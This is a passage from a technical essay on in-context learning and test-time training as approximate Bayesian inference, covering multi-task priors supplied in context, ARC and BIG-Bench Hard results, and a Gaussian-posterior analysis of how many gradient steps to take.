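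A stack of such layers averages over the examples, so when the number of shots changes, it has the same weakness as MAML with a mean loss. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single trained linear layer had weights that matched their construction, and that deeper models beat plain gradient descent by learning to correct for curvature.

The construction requires linear attention, squared error and a convenient arrangement of inputs and labels. It proves that transformers can take gradient steps in context, but not that large language models do. *Iterative Amortized Inference* says it is unclear how far such findings generalise. Gradient descent can also be compatible with Bayesian inference. *Context-Adaptive Inference* proves that, with squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features, explicit and implicit adaptation are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression. With matching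 settings, the predictions of kernel ridge regression are the posterior means of a Gaussian process.

### Supplying the prior in the context

A PFN's prior is part of its weights, so changing it normally requires more training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) avoids this by putting datasets from related tasks in the input before the target task's examples. The transformer has to infer the prior from these datasets and apply it to the target task. This moves estimating the prior, which MAML does in its outer loop, into the forward pass.

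In the linear regression experiments, each dataset had eight coefficients with variance 1 around a mean μ. Each input to the transformer contained 20 datasets of 50 points that shared the same μ, which varied between −8 and 8 across inputs. The 160 coefficients in an input are enough to estimate μ to within about 0.08 (author's own calculation). The transformer's predictions closely matched those of hierarchical MCMC, which was given the form of the model but, like the transformer, had to infer μ.

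To test whether the transformer had treated all the points as examples of one task, Zhu and colleagues kept the target task fixed and changed only the related datasets. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian learner with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled all the data.

When μ was outside the training range and the target task had few examples, the transformer did better than hierarchical MCMC. MCMC, the exact method, could not infer values of μ that its prior excluded, whereas the transformer extrapolated. The transformer did better here because it did not follow Bayes' rule under the training prior. With heavy-tailed priors, however, the two methods failed in nearly the same cases.

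Zhu and colleagues also predicted air temperatures, using related datasets from the same region at other times. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training → test period | Related datasets | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of 2019 | 0 | −2.02 | 0.004 |
| Random split of 2019 | 2 | −2.33 | 0.003 |
| First half → second half of 2019 | 0 | −0.39 | 0.007 |
| First half → second half of 2019 | 2 | 7.13 | 1.254 |

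The related datasets improved predictions when training covered all the seasons, but made them far worse under a seasonal shift. Validation did not reveal this because it used the last two weeks of the first period, where the version with related datasets scored better. A version that ignored the order of the datasets performed much better under the shift, but it too did better without the related datasets.

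### Test-time training on reasoning tasks

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) tested gradient steps on two difficult few-shot benchmarks. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver uses a few examples to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult language tasks.

For each task, the method trains the model to predict each example from the others. On ARC, it creates more training data by applying reversible changes to the grids, such as rotations and reflections. It trains a separate small LoRA adapter for each task and discards it afterwards. At test time, the model solves several transformed versions of the puzzle and combines the answers by voting.

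With test-time training, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on ARC's public validation set, and 61.9% when combined with a method that searches for programs. Accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without test-time training. On BIG-Bench Hard with ten examples, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Removing the transformations, training on separate input–output pairs instead of whole prompts, and sharing one adapter across tasks each lowered performance on ARC.

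In Bayesian terms, the transformations add the prior knowledge that a puzzle's rule, suitably transformed, should still apply when the grids are rotated. Part of the ARC gain therefore comes from information that is not in the original examples. The language results depend less on such knowledge, so they are better evidence that gradient steps can improve on a single pass.

Test-time training remains difficult to tune. In an October 2026 preprint, Wakayama cites reports that extra steps can reduce accuracy and that results depend heavily on which weights are updated, and says principled guidance is still lacking. Commercial results offer little guidance on tuning either. TabPFN-3.5's "Thinking" mode uses more computation on each dataset and scores 20 Elo points higher on BeyondArena, but Prior Labs keeps the method secret, so it may not involve gradient steps.

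### Test-time training as a Gaussian posterior mean

Wakayama's analysis starts from the errors that remain after in-context learning. For each of the n examples in the prompt, the model predicts the label from the other n − 1 examples, so that it can't copy the label from its input. The residual rᵢ is the true label minus this prediction. On average, it equals the correction that would turn the model's prediction into the Bayesian one.

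Suppose that the steps are few and change only some of the weights, so that predictions are approximately linear in the weight change φ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to φ, and let K = JJᵀ. An entry of K is large when the same weight change affects two examples' predictions strongly and in the same direction. After T gradient steps from φ = 0 with scaled step size ρ, the correction to the predictions is

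[I − (I − ρK)^T] r

This is the early-stopping formula from the analysis of MAML, now applied to corrections instead of task parameters. If ρ is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, the correction is exactly the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance

σ² [(I − ρK)^(−T) − I]

where σ² is the noise variance of the residuals. More steps make this prior wider, and a different choice of weights to update changes its shape.

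Wakayama uses this prior only to describe what the algorithm computes, and does not claim that real residuals follow it. This prior is also further from an ordinary prior than MAML's. In linear regression, MAML's implied prior depends on the support inputs but not on their labels. Here K comes from a network whose input includes the other examples' labels, so the prior depends on those labels too.

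To find when the steps help, Wakayama compares them with the best correction under a Gaussian process in which the true corrections have covariance τ²K. The Gaussian process is again a benchmark, not a claim about real residuals. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the best correction keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/τ²) of the residual, while T steps keep 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T. The Bayes gap is a weighted sum of the squared differences between these two fractions, and a direction contributes only if it also affects the query's prediction.

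For a single direction, test-time training improves on in-context learning exactly when it keeps less than twice the Bayesian fraction. The following table applies the formulas to λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and is not from Wakayama's paper.

| Noise-to-signal ratio, σ²/τ² | Bayesian fraction | Best number of steps | Bayes gap after 8 steps, relative to no steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.08 |
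| 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1 | 22 |

Eight steps remove nearly all of the Bayes gap in the first two cases but more than triple it in the third. No fixed number of steps can suit prompts with different noise levels. Taking steps without limit fits everything the chosen weights can express, including the noise. Wakayama proves that this is suboptimal when these weights can move the prompt's predictions in at least three independent directions. No number of steps will recover any part of the correction that the weights cannot express.

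### Choosing the steps and the weights to update

Wakayama's remedy is to choose T separately for each prompt by maximising the evidence, the probability of the residuals under the Gaussian model. This is equivalent to minimising

(1/2n) [log det Σ_T + rᵀ Σ_T^(−1) r], with Σ_T = σ² (I − ρK)^(−T)

The first term penalises a prior that is too wide, and the second penalises one too narrow to explain the residuals. If every direction has the same eigenvalue λ, the minimum is at the T for which (1 − ρλ)^(−T) equals the mean squared residual divided by σ². With λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a ratio of 2, the minimum is at 6.6 steps, consistent with the table. If the residuals are no larger than the noise, the minimum is at zero steps.

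Ten examples determine the number of steps only loosely. The mean of ten squared Gaussian residuals has a relative standard deviation of 45%. When the true ratio is 2, an estimate one standard deviation too low gives about one step, and an estimate one standard deviation too high gives about ten. The noise variance σ² must also include the uncertainty that even a perfect in-context learner would have about the next label. If it covers only label noise, the method will take steps when there is nothing to correct.

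The choice of T has a PAC-Bayes guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score of the chosen T on new residuals is at most its score on the observed ones plus

√[ v (log m + log(1/δ)) / n ]

where m is the number of candidate values of T and v measures how badly the candidate models can fit the true residuals. The guarantee concerns the residuals' log probability and not the error on the query.

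The bound is also loose for short prompts. With ten examples, 20 candidates, δ = 0.05 and v = 1, the added term is 0.77. In the example with a ratio of 2, taking the best number of steps instead of none changes the expected score by only 0.15. The added term would need about 250 examples to shrink to that size (author's own calculation).

To choose the weights, Wakayama scores each transformer block by how strongly it affects the query's prediction in directions that the prompt reveals. This takes one extra backward pass through the query's output. A simpler score leaves out the query and is higher for blocks that explain the prompt well.

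Wakayama tested both ideas on distilgpt2, a small language model. In each of 2,000 tasks, the model was given ten examples in the prompt and had to add a hidden number to a digit and give the last digit of the sum. Some tasks had correct labels, while in others each label had a 55% chance of being replaced with a random digit.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| In-context learning, no steps | 0.0747 |
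| Eight steps for every prompt | 0.0734 |
| Steps chosen by evidence, fixed σ² | 0.0722 |
| Steps chosen by evidence, estimated σ² | 0.0719 |

The differences are statistically significant in paired tests, and the evidence method chose fewer steps for noisy prompts, as the theory predicts. But the best version reduced the error by only 4%. Always guessing the middle of the range would give an error of 0.102 (author's own calculation), while a learner that knew the form of the rule could solve every clean task from a single example, so most of the Bayes gap remained.

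In the second experiment, choosing blocks with the query in mind consistently beat choosing them at random. Blocks chosen only to fit the prompt often did so well without improving the query prediction.

The theory covers a few gradient steps on a restricted set of weights, with labelled examples and squared error, but not training without labels or updates large enough to change the network's features. The experiments by Akyürek and colleagues used a different loss and much larger models, so the theory can suggest hypotheses about their results but does not explain them.

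### One pass, extra steps or an explicit posterior

One pass is the natural starting point when the new task resembles the training tasks, especially if there are many tasks and little time for each. We can check the resemblance by predicting each support example from the others and dividing the squared error by the model's predicted variance. For a well-calibrated regression model, this ratio averages close to 1. With ten examples, an average of 1.5 could easily be due to chance, so pooling the results over several tasks is better. For classification, held-out log-likelihood serves the same purpose.

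If the errors are too large and datasets from similar tasks are available, a model trained to use those datasets can adjust its prior without gradient steps. The temperature results are a reason to test the model on data from a later period or a different group instead of a random split.

Extra steps make sense when the errors are still too large and follow a pattern that the support set can reveal. They add computation to every task and require choosing the step count and which weights to update. A small adapter, leave-one-out training and a step count chosen for each prompt are sensible defaults. The candidate step counts should always include zero, which may be best for noisy prompts.

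An explicit posterior is worth computing when the aim is to learn about the parameters, such as the size of a treatment's effect, or when a decision depends on several predictions jointly. It requires a likelihood with meaningful parameters. For common statistical models, a transformer can generate the posterior samples in context, as Reuter, Rudner and colleagues showed in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025). For a single dataset and a likelihood that is quick to evaluate, running MCMC is usually simpler than training a network to replace it.
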